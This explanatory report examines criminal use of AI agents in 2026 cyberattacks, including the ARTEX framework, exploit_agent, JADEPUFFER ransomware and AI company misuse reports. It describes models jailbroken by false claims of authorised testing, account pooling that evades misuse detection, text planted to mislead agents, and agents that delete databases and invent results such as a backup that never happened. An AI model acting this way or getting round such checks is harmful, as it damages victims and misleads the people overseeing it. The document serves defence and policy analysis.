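Security companies often recommend using AI to defend against AI attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* has a section headed "We Need Agents to Fight Agents" and argues that human-driven security work can't keep up with autonomous attacks. Mandiant also tells organisations to begin using AI in defence. Both companies sell security products or services. So does Google, which published separate guidance on agent attacks in October, in Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

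The argument about speed is sound, but it does not by itself justify using agents, because an ordinary rule can end a session in less than a second and costs almost nothing to run. An agent is more useful for the work that comes next, such as reading a thousand log entries and explaining which machines the intruder touched, which could save a security team hours. The companies have not published a comparison of losses from similar attacks at similar organisations with and without defensive agents. Evidence of a difference would strengthen their case.

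CISA, which has no product to sell, lists familiar measures as immediate actions, including fewer exposed systems, faster patching, stronger logins and narrower permissions. It has not tested them against agents in a controlled trial either, but there is a better case for putting them first because each one removes something an attack needs, whether a person or an agent carries it out.

A defensive agent can also create new risks. It has to read logs, emails and files that an attacker may have written, so text like that in Dustmaker could mislead it. To respond quickly, it needs permission to suspend accounts and disconnect machines. An attacker who tricked it into using those powers might shut down the victim's systems without deploying ransomware.

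## Where do criminals get models and agents, and can the supply be cut off?

Another way to limit attacks is to keep AI agents out of criminals' hands. An agent needs a model and a harness. Many harnesses are free, so most efforts to cut off the supply concentrate on models. Criminals get those in four main ways:

| Source | Cost to the criminal | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription or paid account | The normal price, or less with free trials | The AI company |
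| Stolen account or key | The underground price, or nothing for the thief | The account's owner and the AI company |
| Hijacked cloud account | Very little, because the victim gets the bill | The account's owner and the cloud company |
| Open-weight model with free agent software | Hardware or a hosting fee | The host, or nobody if the model runs on the criminal's own machine |

### Ordinary subscriptions

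Criminals can sign up for a model like any other customer. The security company Check Point describes an operation called Bissa, whose operator used Anthropic's Claude through its standard API to read a scanner's code, fix problems, improve data collection and pick out the most valuable access. Check Point documented no jailbreak, meaning a trick to get round a model's safeguards. Much of this work looks like everyday programming, so a single request may have given Anthropic no reason to suspect a crime.

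The price of AI is unlikely to put off an established gang. Even the $1,500 that some ARTEX campaigns spent is much less than RansomHub's $5,000 deposit.

A bigger drawback for the criminal is that the AI company handles every prompt and may also hold a phone number or payment details that could help the police. Some attackers therefore spread their use over many accounts. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group that tried to use a script to register premium accounts and cancel them immediately. A second China-linked group used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Both groups used publicly available tools, so criminals could do the same.

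Pooling accounts makes heavy use harder to detect. Someone who sends 3,000 requests a day through 50 accounts sends only 60 from each, which could be one programmer's normal work. GTIG suggests that AI companies look for the network infrastructure that relays use, which can link accounts that otherwise seem unrelated.

### The market in stolen AI accounts

Average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to GTIG's September tracker. Mitchell reports that demand rose sharply for log-ins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. The press reports don't include actual prices.

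The doubling could have several causes. Buyers may want more accounts, or AI companies may be closing stolen ones faster, leaving fewer to sell. The mix of accounts on sale may also have changed. Suppose nine out of ten accounts cost $5 and the tenth, for a coding tool, costs $100. The average is $14.50. If coding accounts grow to three out of ten, the average rises to $33.50, even though no account has become more expensive.

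Some buyers may be ordinary users who want a cheap subscription or live in a country where the company does not sell its models. The price rise is good evidence that AI access has become more valuable to thieves, but weaker evidence that more criminals are running agents.

Morris suggests in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that attackers steal access when buying it is too expensive. That may be true of heavy users, but a stolen account also hides who is using it. Bissa collected keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and at least five other AI services. Check Point thinks the attackers probably meant to use these keys in later crimes, which investigators would trace to the keys' real owners.

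Thieves have adapted their tools to find such keys. Infostealers used to concentrate on web browsers, but Mitchell reports that some now look for the configuration files of coding assistants. These files can contain API keys in plain text and settings that determine which model handles a request. Software that connects to many models is an even better target because it may hold keys for several companies. That is one reason TeamPCP's poisoned version of LiteLLM was so serious.

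The owner of a stolen account may be slow to notice the theft. Criminals who use a stolen API key usually add to the owner's bill, but a subscription with a fixed monthly price costs the same whoever uses it, so the only sign might be reaching a usage limit unusually early. The AI company has a better chance of noticing, because it can see an account suddenly connect from another country or start sending a different kind of request.

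### Hijacked cloud accounts

An attacker can take over a cloud account and set up AI there instead of stealing access to one AI service. In the case GTIG reported in September, the attacker got in with the exposed GitHub token, switched on the cloud's AI services for businesses, installed tools for reaching models and started new virtual computers. The attacker then asked for a higher limit on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

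Morris calls this "LLMjacking". Neither press account reports whether the attacker got the extra processors or what the AI was for. The attacker could have run hacking agents, sold access or done something unrelated to hacking.

An attacker in this position can use the models that the cloud company offers as a service, which usually come with that company's rules and monitoring. The attacker can also rent graphics processors and install an open-weight model, in which case no AI company handles the prompts. The cloud company may still see that the processors are busy, but this is also true of many legitimate customers.

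The request for more processors was a good opportunity to catch the intruder. Cloud companies limit how many a customer can rent, partly because the chips are scarce and expensive. When a company that has never used them suddenly asks for dozens, it is worth calling to confirm the request, preferably on a number the intruder could not have changed. An intruder who stayed within the existing limit would not trigger this check.

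### Open-weight models and free agent software

The lone operator in Zhuhai and the PaperCut operator both combined a DeepSeek model with agent software from another source. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were also the most common models on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. The FBI says this was because they are capable and fairly cheap, and because they showed no visible safeguards when users presented their requests as security testing.

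Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay DeepSeek or another host to run them. The host could then watch for misuse, as OpenAI or Anthropic could. But a criminal who loses access to one host can move to another or download the model, which isn't possible with Claude or Gemini. The FBI does not say how many of the attackers used a host and how many ran the model themselves.

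When a model runs on the criminal's own hardware, investigators may have to wait for a mistake like the one that led Unit 42 to the lone operator's logs. In an article on IT Voice, Check Point writes that every operation it documented came to light through attackers' errors or monitoring by providers, and none through the victims' own defences.

That finding probably understates how much victims notice. When a victim stops an intruder early, nobody may learn that an agent was involved, so the case would not appear in a report on AI. Blackpoint, for example, had already stopped an attack on a PaperCut server when it found the operator's open folder and learned about the agents.

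### How testing tools became attack tools

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers use many of the same techniques as criminals, and the main difference is that testers have the owner's permission. Software that automates a tester's job can therefore automate much of a criminal's job too.

ARTEX is the best-known example. A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how it works. The user supplies a target and a goal. One agent divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The agents record their findings in a shared map of the target, so later agents can build on earlier results. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the user can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or several others.

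Autumn-27 intended ARTEX for authorised testing, but attackers were using it by August. On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant published guidance through Google Cloud on intrusions in which attackers had used ARTEX and similar frameworks against real organisations. Less than eight weeks earlier, GTIG had described only the more advanced attackers as beginning to move to agents.

The FBI describes financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also lists an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 accounts belonging to other organisations. The FBI does not give a motive for that attack, and the attackers may not have used all of the accounts.

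Cisco Talos found that the main users of ARTEX in attacks were financially motivated criminals and China-linked groups. It also found ARTEX on machines with other tools, including one for phishing and two for controlling hacked computers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of about 1,400 exposed installations had other malicious tools alongside them. Some of these may not be criminal, because testers who imitate attackers also use such tools.

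Similar frameworks include PentAGI, HexStrike AI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. Some are very easy to set up. Cisco Talos describes one, Hephaestus, that installs with a single script and can be controlled entirely through Telegram. These frameworks can also use paid criminal services, including some that solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. Criminals can therefore rent much of what their agents need, just as ransomware crews buy access and malware from specialists.

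### What AI companies can do

As a first safeguard, AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with a crime, but a legitimate tester may ask for the same thing. A model usually can't check whether a user has permission to test a system. Refusing every such request would make it useless to testers, so it has to accept some users' word and will sometimes help a criminal. GTIG has seen attackers pose as security experts to get help from Gemini.

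Dividing the work makes it even harder for a model to refuse. ARTEX breaks a goal into small tasks, some of which are routine, such as listing the services on a machine. A model given only one task may not detect the purpose of the whole job.

Misuse detection can deal with this better, because the company can look at many requests together. One request to check a server's version is unremarkable, but ten thousand requests about servers that belong to unrelated organisations suggest mass scanning. Google uses what it learns from attackers to improve Gemini and the classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse. But it can do this only for its own services, and pooled accounts may hide the pattern of requests.

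Once a company detects misuse, it can close the account. This may stop an attack in progress and at least forces the attacker to replace the account, but replacement can be quick. GTIG examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends information about a phone's screen to Gemini and follows the instructions it gets back. Its operators could replace its Gemini key remotely, without reinstalling the malware. Google also disabled other assets it had tied to the malware, which probably disrupted the operation more than cancelling one key.

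Companies also have to ban accounts quickly. If a company closes an account a day after a campaign like the six-hour credential theft, it may prevent the next campaign, but the criminals already have the credentials.

A company can also limit who gets its strongest models. Check Point reports that Anthropic restricted a new model after internal tests showed it could find and exploit large numbers of vulnerabilities on its own. Selected defenders can then use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals have anything similar. This advantage lasts only until another company releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions, and it depends on defenders fixing what they find in the meantime.

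None of these measures works well against a downloaded model. Its maker can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone with the model's files can retrain it to comply. The maker receives no prompts to check and has no account to close. It can publish a safer version later, but criminals can keep using the old one. Governments could try to stop companies from releasing models that are especially good at hacking, but this would require several countries to cooperate and wouldn't affect existing copies.

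Restrictions on commercial models can still reduce the harm. Some criminals will not bother to set up an alternative, and others may have to use a weaker model that makes more mistakes. But the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models suggests that criminals are often willing to accept a weaker model. Those who attack known flaws on thousands of machines may not need the best one.

### What happened when ARTEX came down

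Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October. Cox (2026), in *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, quotes the developer's statement that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer said ARTEX would become closed-source and updates would stop. By then other people had copies, and Cox spoke to several who were offering theirs to anyone.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the software, visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX was taken down. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

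The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but the figures do not show that it made things worse. The other 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. August had so few that nearly all of these must have appeared in September and early October, averaging roughly 150 a week, so growth was already rapid. News of the attacks probably also attracted new users, and some may have hurried to get a copy before it disappeared.

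An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal. By 24 November, users had made more than 6,900 forks, or copies that developers can change. But the translation cannot explain most of the new consoles, because about 80% of those with a readable title used the Chinese interface.

The total of 8,427 ARTEX consoles doesn't show how many criminals use the tool, because many consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, who attack their own organisation or a client with permission. The total also counts a console twice if it moves to a new address, and the typical console stayed visible for only eight days. But it misses consoles behind firewalls. About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week, which is a better guide than the total to how many people were using ARTEX at one time.

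Other counts are lower. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 2,557 systems that had hosted the software, 1,608 of them live in early November. The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 may come from the same research, so it may not be independent confirmation.

The Chinese security firm ThreatBook also failed to cut off the supply of CyberStrikeAI. It bought the tool in late September and discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project already had more than 1,300 forks, and that independent ones were still available after the removal. ThreatBook warned that such copies might not be safe. That risk could deter some criminals too, since a stranger's copy may contain malware aimed at its users.

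Withdrawing a framework may have a slower effect. Without updates from its original developer, it can stop working with newer models or miss recent flaws. But other developers can take over that work, and one of ARTEX's thousands of forks could become its successor.

### Should testing tools stay open?

Supporters of open tools can point to the defenders who use them. A small organisation that cannot pay for regular penetration tests could run a free framework on its own systems and fix the weaknesses it finds. Open code also lets the organisation check where the results go, which matters because a list of its weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

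Security researchers also benefit from open frameworks, because they can take one apart, see how it behaves and write rules to detect it. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Amazon executives see recognisable traces in these tools, although attackers who use them can still move quickly and blend in. The company ReversingLabs studied 184 versions of ARTEX from 11 forks. Some of its findings, such as agents that replaced blocked addresses within minutes, would apply to attackers who use other frameworks.

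The main argument for restricting the supply is that AI tools let people with little skill carry out attacks. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) quotes Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian, who said that "even my grandmother can use it". Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, also a security company, argued that would-be hackers used to lack the ability to carry out their plans and now need only the intent.

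This is true of starting an attack, but less so of succeeding. The lone operator had a capable agent and public exploits, but the agent confirmed no break-ins. The groups that Microsoft named already had their own methods and used ARTEX to speed them up. Meyers also said these tools use known kinds of flaws, which defenders know how to deal with. A beginner with ARTEX is therefore most dangerous to the many organisations that have neglected basic security.

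Defenders and criminals also do not benefit equally from the same tool. If it finds 20 weaknesses in a company's network, the company has to fix all 20, and some repairs may take months, while a criminal may need only one. Free testing tools most help defenders with the staff and money to act on the results, and organisations that cannot afford a penetration tester are often short of both.

As a middle course, developers could offer testing agents as an online service that checks who is using them. The provider could require customers to prove that they control a website before testing it, for example by placing a code on it. This would exclude some honest researchers, and it would not work for open-source software because anyone could remove the check. It also would not affect the copies of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI already in circulation. The developer of any future tool of this kind would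 have to choose the restricted version before publishing any code.

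## How much do people still decide?

Criminals who have a model and an attack framework still choose how much of the work to hand over. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) reports that attackers used Claude in "autonomous" operations that included reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. "Autonomous" could mean that the agent did everything unsupervised, or that it waited for a person's approval before each new stage.

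A simple scale makes the cases easier to compare:

1. The model advises. It explains an error message or suggests a tool, and a person does the rest.
2. The model carries out single steps. It writes an exploit or ranks some stolen accounts, and a person decides what to do next.
3. The agent runs a stage. For example, it finds vulnerable servers, choosing its own steps and handling errors, and then a person starts the next stage.
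4. The agent runs the whole attack toward a goal a person set, from the first break-in to the theft or the ransom note.

To place a case, it helps to ask who chose the targets, approved the break-ins, corrected the errors and collected the money. The criminals with the zero-day exploit in May and the operator of Bissa apparently used AI for single steps, such as writing code or picking out valuable access. In four other cases, agents did more:

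| Case | Who chose the targets? | Who approved the break-ins? | Who corrected errors? | What the agents ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator in Zhuhai | The agent, after the hacker set a task | The hacker, who made every confirmed break-in by hand | The agent, during its own search | One stage, finding targets |
| UAT-10147 | The group, which compiled long lists | Unknown | Unknown | Scanning and exploitation, on at least one website |
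| Six-hour credential theft | The agents, using the attacker's instructions | Apparently the attacker, in advance | The agents | Most stages after the first break-in |
| PaperCut | The operator chose the product and excluded some countries, and the tools found servers | The operator, at least in part | Mostly the agents | Several stages |

None of the published accounts of these cases describes an agent collecting money.

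Approval is hard to judge because a person can give it in advance. Unit 42 found that the lone operator had turned off approval requests in two coding assistants. An agent with those settings can attack a server without asking, but only because its owner chose to allow it. The PaperCut operator received at least one request for permission, so that operator had not approved everything in advance.

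### What changed after September

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, although journalists disagreed about how broadly it meant this. In the next edition of its tracker, published on 16 November 2026, GTIG described a system that came much closer.

GTIG found the system, a multi-agent framework called exploit_agent, on a staging server, where attackers keep tools and stolen data. The owner had left the server exposed to the internet. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, and Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describe how it worked:

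1. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the program's code before and after the change.
2. It used language models to work out which flaw the patch fixed. Some of these models ran locally, and others were leading models from AI companies.
3. It drafted an exploit for the flaw.
4. It launched the exploit without asking anyone for approval.

The PaperCut operator's agents also compared old and new versions of a program, but the operator had chosen the program and set up a workspace for it. The exploit_agent framework could repeat the process for one patch after another. A person who switched it on once might therefore start attacks on products they had never thought about, including attacks using flaws that became public later.

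Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case GTIG had identified of an attacker automating the work of finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Earlier cases may have gone undetected, especially since GTIG's evidence for this one came from a server that its owner had failed to protect.

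Otto goes further, describing an attack with no human in the loop at any stage. But the Google quote he uses covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which end once the attacker is inside. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. It is unclear whether agents or a person ran those scripts.

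The server contained data from victims, so the operator had broken into real systems. Some of that data could have come from guessed passwords or from attacks that did not involve the framework. A comment in a configuration file labelled the language model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests that the operator was still testing the framework. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more carefully than the headlines did, telling Information Age that it was set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

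exploit_agent therefore ranks on the scale as having run several connected stages, up to and including the break-in. It may have run whole attacks, but the public evidence does not show that it did.

Other attackers in the November tracker used agents for a narrower range of work. Riley reports that one used the CAIRN framework during an intrusion at a US aerospace organisation. Another used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October. GTIG found that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. After an unexpected response from a server, an agent with permission to continue may try ten more methods and set off an alarm with each, where an experienced intruder might stop. GTIG expects that as the tools improve, attackers will become stealthier and people will do less of the work.

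### Why known flaws are easier to automate

Studying a patch is a much smaller problem for an agent than searching for a zero-day. If a security fix changes 40 lines of a 500,000-line web application, an agent studying the patch can start with those 40 lines. An agent looking for a zero-day might have to search all 500,000 without knowing whether they contain a usable flaw.

The agent can also test an exploit on both versions, since a good one should work on the old version and fail on the patched one. If it fails on both, the agent can revise it and try again. If it works on both, the agent may have found something other than the flaw the patch fixed. Someone looking for a zero-day can't make this comparison because there is no patched version yet.

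According to Riley, GTIG believes that attackers may find it more efficient to use models on known flaws because there is a limited amount of material to study. He also reports that, in the PaperCut case, Huntress and other security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Skilled researchers may get more out of a model than a typical criminal does, but their results show that owners may have little time to install a fix.

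Known flaws also have drawbacks for the attacker. A patch often contains changes unrelated to security, and fewer systems remain vulnerable as owners install the patch.

Because exploit_agent worked from patches, it is not evidence that agents can find zero-days and attack with them unaided. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, but that count includes attacks by both people and agents, so it doesn't establish whether agents can do this unaided either.

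### What the Russian comments can show

Otto's headline attributes the attack to Russian-speaking hackers, based on comments in the framework's files. One was an instruction for the user to enter the model keys "right here, not in the chat". GTIG did not name a group or a state.

People speak Russian in many countries, and the person who wrote the comments may not be the person who ran the attacks. The operator could have copied the files from someone else or left the comments to mislead investigators. A coding assistant may also have written the comments. The instruction about the chat sounds like something an assistant would write for a user who was about to paste secret keys into the conversation. In that case, the comments would show which language the user used with the assistant, which is a clue but doesn't identify the user.

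The motive is also unclear. Data on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator also had a script that removed other attackers' web shells. Someone who sells access would want to keep rivals out, but so might a spy or anyone else who planned to use the hacked servers for a while. None of the accounts mentions a ransom demand or a sale. The case is good evidence of what attackers can automate, but the operator may not have been after money.

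### JADEPUFFER and the lost key

The best-documented attack for money that an agent ran almost from start to finish came before either tracker. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, gives the original investigation by the cloud security company Sysdig, where he is director of threat research. Sysdig calls the case the first documented example of agentic ransomware, and JADEPUFFER is its name for the attacker. The attack took place in late June 2026 and went roughly as follows:

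1. The agent entered an internet-facing Langflow server through a known flaw.
2. It searched the server for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and then looked for other systems it could reach. One storage service still had its default password.
3. It logged in to the main target, a separate server with a company database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. It already had the database's administrator password.
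4. It gave itself an administrator account in Nacos.
5. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact.
6. It deleted entire databases.

Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code from the attack. Many contained comments explaining what the code was for and which databases were most valuable. People seldom write such comments in code they intend to use once, but language models often do. The agent also acted on ordinary sentences that someone had planted on a system it attacked. A conventional scanner would have ignored them. The planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, although Clark says the database server belonged to a real victim.

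The agent's handling of a failed login is stronger evidence. It could not log in to the Nacos account it had created, probably because a faulty step had saved a blank password entry. Twelve seconds later, it tested another possible login while preparing a simpler password. Nineteen seconds after that, it deleted the account and created it again by a different method. The next login worked. The agent also adapted its response to each of several unrelated errors, which would be hard to script in advance.

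A person still made some of the most important decisions. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that the attack was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making", but that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Sysdig did not see the agent find the database password, and CyberScoop reports that a person had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. Even with this much human preparation, JADEPUFFER belongs at the top of the scale, where the agent runs the attack toward a person's goal.

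The extortion went badly because the attacker had made no proper arrangement to deliver what the ransom note promised. The code displayed the encryption key once but did not save it or send it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. He may be slightly too certain. The agent evidently received the results of its other commands, so its session log could still contain a copy of the key, though the attacker would have to know it was there.

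The Bitcoin address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, and language models have probably seen it many times in training. It also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled the wallet or the model had reproduced the example, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Neither Clark nor CyberScoop reports that the victim paid.

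Clark argues that ransomware no longer requires much skill. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel is more sceptical. He thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled and pointed out that a person was still directing the model (Scholes, 2026, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*). The two views are compatible, because the agent supplied enough technical skill to damage a real company, but that was not enough to run a working extortion business. Clark's assessment fits the case less well than Costello's, which is that AI makes it cheaper for small gangs to do work that might once have required a specialist.

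JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server in July. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) linked the two attacks through the contact address in the ransom notes. This time, the attacker brought purpose-built ransomware that could encrypt about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to build them. When the agent failed to download the ransomware onto the server, it spent about five and a half minutes writing and revising programs to get around this.

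The new ransomware stored each encryption key in a form that only someone with the attacker's private key could read, so the attacker could, in principle, restore a paying victim's files. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the ransomware, but Clark sees it as a sign that the operator was investing in reusable tools. The agent had repaired a failed login in under a minute, while the far more serious problem with the key remained until the next attack. Unlike a failed login, a lost key causes no error, and the attacker may learn of it only when a victim pays and asks for the files back.

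Sysdig found no evidence of data theft in either attack.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and what data to take.

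A percentage like this can understate how much people mattered. Suppose agents carry out 900 of the 1,000 actions in an attack. The person's 100 actions may include choosing the victim and deciding to break in, without which the other 900 would not happen. A campaign could also be 99% automated and still stop for hours because the operator had to approve the next stage and was asleep.

By that measure, JADEPUFFER was more autonomous than the espionage campaign, since Sysdig did not report any human approvals partway through, but it was not a better attack. The spies had more to lose from a mistake because an agent that attracted attention could expose a secret operation. A criminal who attacks neglected servers can accept more failures, and so has less reason to check each step.

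A later espionage case shows that well-organised attackers still make the main choices. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems between 1 and 4 July 2026 by a suspected China-linked operator. Starting from one government website, agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. They worked in groups of up to eight and looked up attack techniques as they went. Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the framework. Taiwan's government confirmed the attack, but the technical details come from a single company, Dream Security.

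### When agents invent results

Anthropic also found that Claude's output during the 2025 campaign exaggerated results and sometimes included made-up ones. For example, it listed passwords that did not work. The hackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 2026 cases suggest that attackers can partly overcome the problem by making agents test their claims. JADEPUFFER's agent tried to log in to the account it had created, and the failed login led to the repair. The exploit_agent framework ran each exploit it drafted, so a useless one would normally fail before anybody relied on it. The models may still have been wrong often, but the target's response could expose many of their mistakes without a person's help.

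Agents' untested claims remain a problem. Before deleting the databases, JADEPUFFER's agent wrote in a comment that it had already backed up the data to another server. Clark found no evidence of a backup. If the comment was wrong, the agent had destroyed data that the attacker might otherwise have sold or used to demand a ransom.

In the Taiwan attack, the agents reviewed samples of code and reported weaknesses, but none led to a confirmed exploit. The successful break-ins came from testing the live systems, where wrong guesses failed quickly.

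The makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. Someone who publishes an exploit without running it can easily pass on a model's mistake, and attackers and defenders then waste time discovering that the exploit doesn't work.

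Automatic tests are only as reliable as their definition of success. The PaperCut operator's tool, for example, wrongly counted its own instructions as proof of a connection. Such tests are also much easier to write for technical steps than for business decisions. A server's response can quickly show whether a password works, but a criminal may have to negotiate for days to find out whether a victim will pay or whether stolen records are worth selling. People are therefore likely to keep making those decisions after agents have taken over the work of breaking in.

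## How common is this, and how far can the reports be trusted?

News stories about criminal agents often mix up three claims: that some criminals use agents, that many do, and that attacks do more harm as a result. A single well-documented case proves the first. To prove the second, researchers would have to count how many attacks in a representative sample involved an agent. To prove the third, they would also need to know what the same criminals would have done without one.

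### Cases from outside Google

Other companies have caught criminals using agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after Google's September tracker, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Several of the criminal cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for Microsoft's cloud login service, from over 40 organisations. The copying took about 34 hours, and Anthropic writes that AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

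In another of these break-ins, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and had full control of a victim's cloud account about three hours later. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to press for a ransom.

Some of the work in these cases didn't need an agent. A French-speaking suspect downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for credentials that programmers had left inside by mistake, and sent the credentials that worked to a Telegram group. A script can do those steps in a fixed order, although AI may have helped write it.

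Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. This person later tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

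An AI company has unusually direct evidence of what an agent did because it receives the requests to its model and the results the harness sends back. But it may not see what the attackers did by hand or with another company's model, so "nearly all of the work" may mean nearly all of the work that Anthropic could see.

### The August 2025 extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a similar crime a year earlier, in which one criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money. In one month, this potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

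The criminal wrote an instruction file with preferred methods and a false story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, helped with the break-ins, collected credentials and chose which data to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

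This happened almost a year before JADEPUFFER, though the criminal threatened to publish data and did not encrypt it. The agent helped set the ransom, which is a business decision rather than a technical one. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

The case is hard to check because the report includes only simulated versions of the ransom note and the agent's summaries. Its phrase "potentially affecting" also leaves unclear how many of the 17 organisations lost data.

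### Amazon's firewall case

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic in and out of a network. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server and described them in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026).

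The firewalls' owners had left management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the firewalls. Because the attacker chose targets indiscriminately and used simple methods, AWS suspects the motive was money. The attacker also went after backup servers, as ransomware crews often do, but AWS does not report a ransom demand.

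The attacker used models from at least two companies to write tools, plan attacks and suggest commands. The attacker gave one model a complete map of one victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more systems. AWS does not describe a model running whole stages of an attack, so this case is better evidence that criminals use AI than that they use agents.

AI also made up for only some of the attacker's lack of skill. The attacker took complete credential databases from several organisations, but usually failed against systems with up-to-date software or closed ports. When an exploit did not work, the attacker could not find out why and moved on to an easier target. About six months later, the PaperCut operator's agents were working out why exploits failed.

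### Nobody has counted the attacks

Anthropic writes that AI carried out or directed the attack in most of the cyber operations in its September report. But the company chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so most criminals who misuse Claude may not use agents.

A broader study by Anthropic covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to make attack tools such as malware. But writing malware does not require an agent, and one person may have had several accounts. The study also includes only people Anthropic caught, and requests for malware are probably easier to spot than requests for ordinary code, which would push the percentage up.

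Incident-response companies could produce a better estimate, because victims hire them whatever tools the attacker used. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives percentages for how attackers got in, which industries they hit and what malware they used, but its key figures do not include the share of attacks that involved AI. Mandiant writes only that attackers increasingly used AI to be more productive. It also describes a credential stealer, QUIETVAULT, that looked for AI tools on infected machines and used them to search for files.

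In the full review, Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. AI could still have played a large role, since attackers can use it to exploit human failures, as in the firewall case. Mandiant's figures cover 2025, before most of the known criminal cases involving agents.

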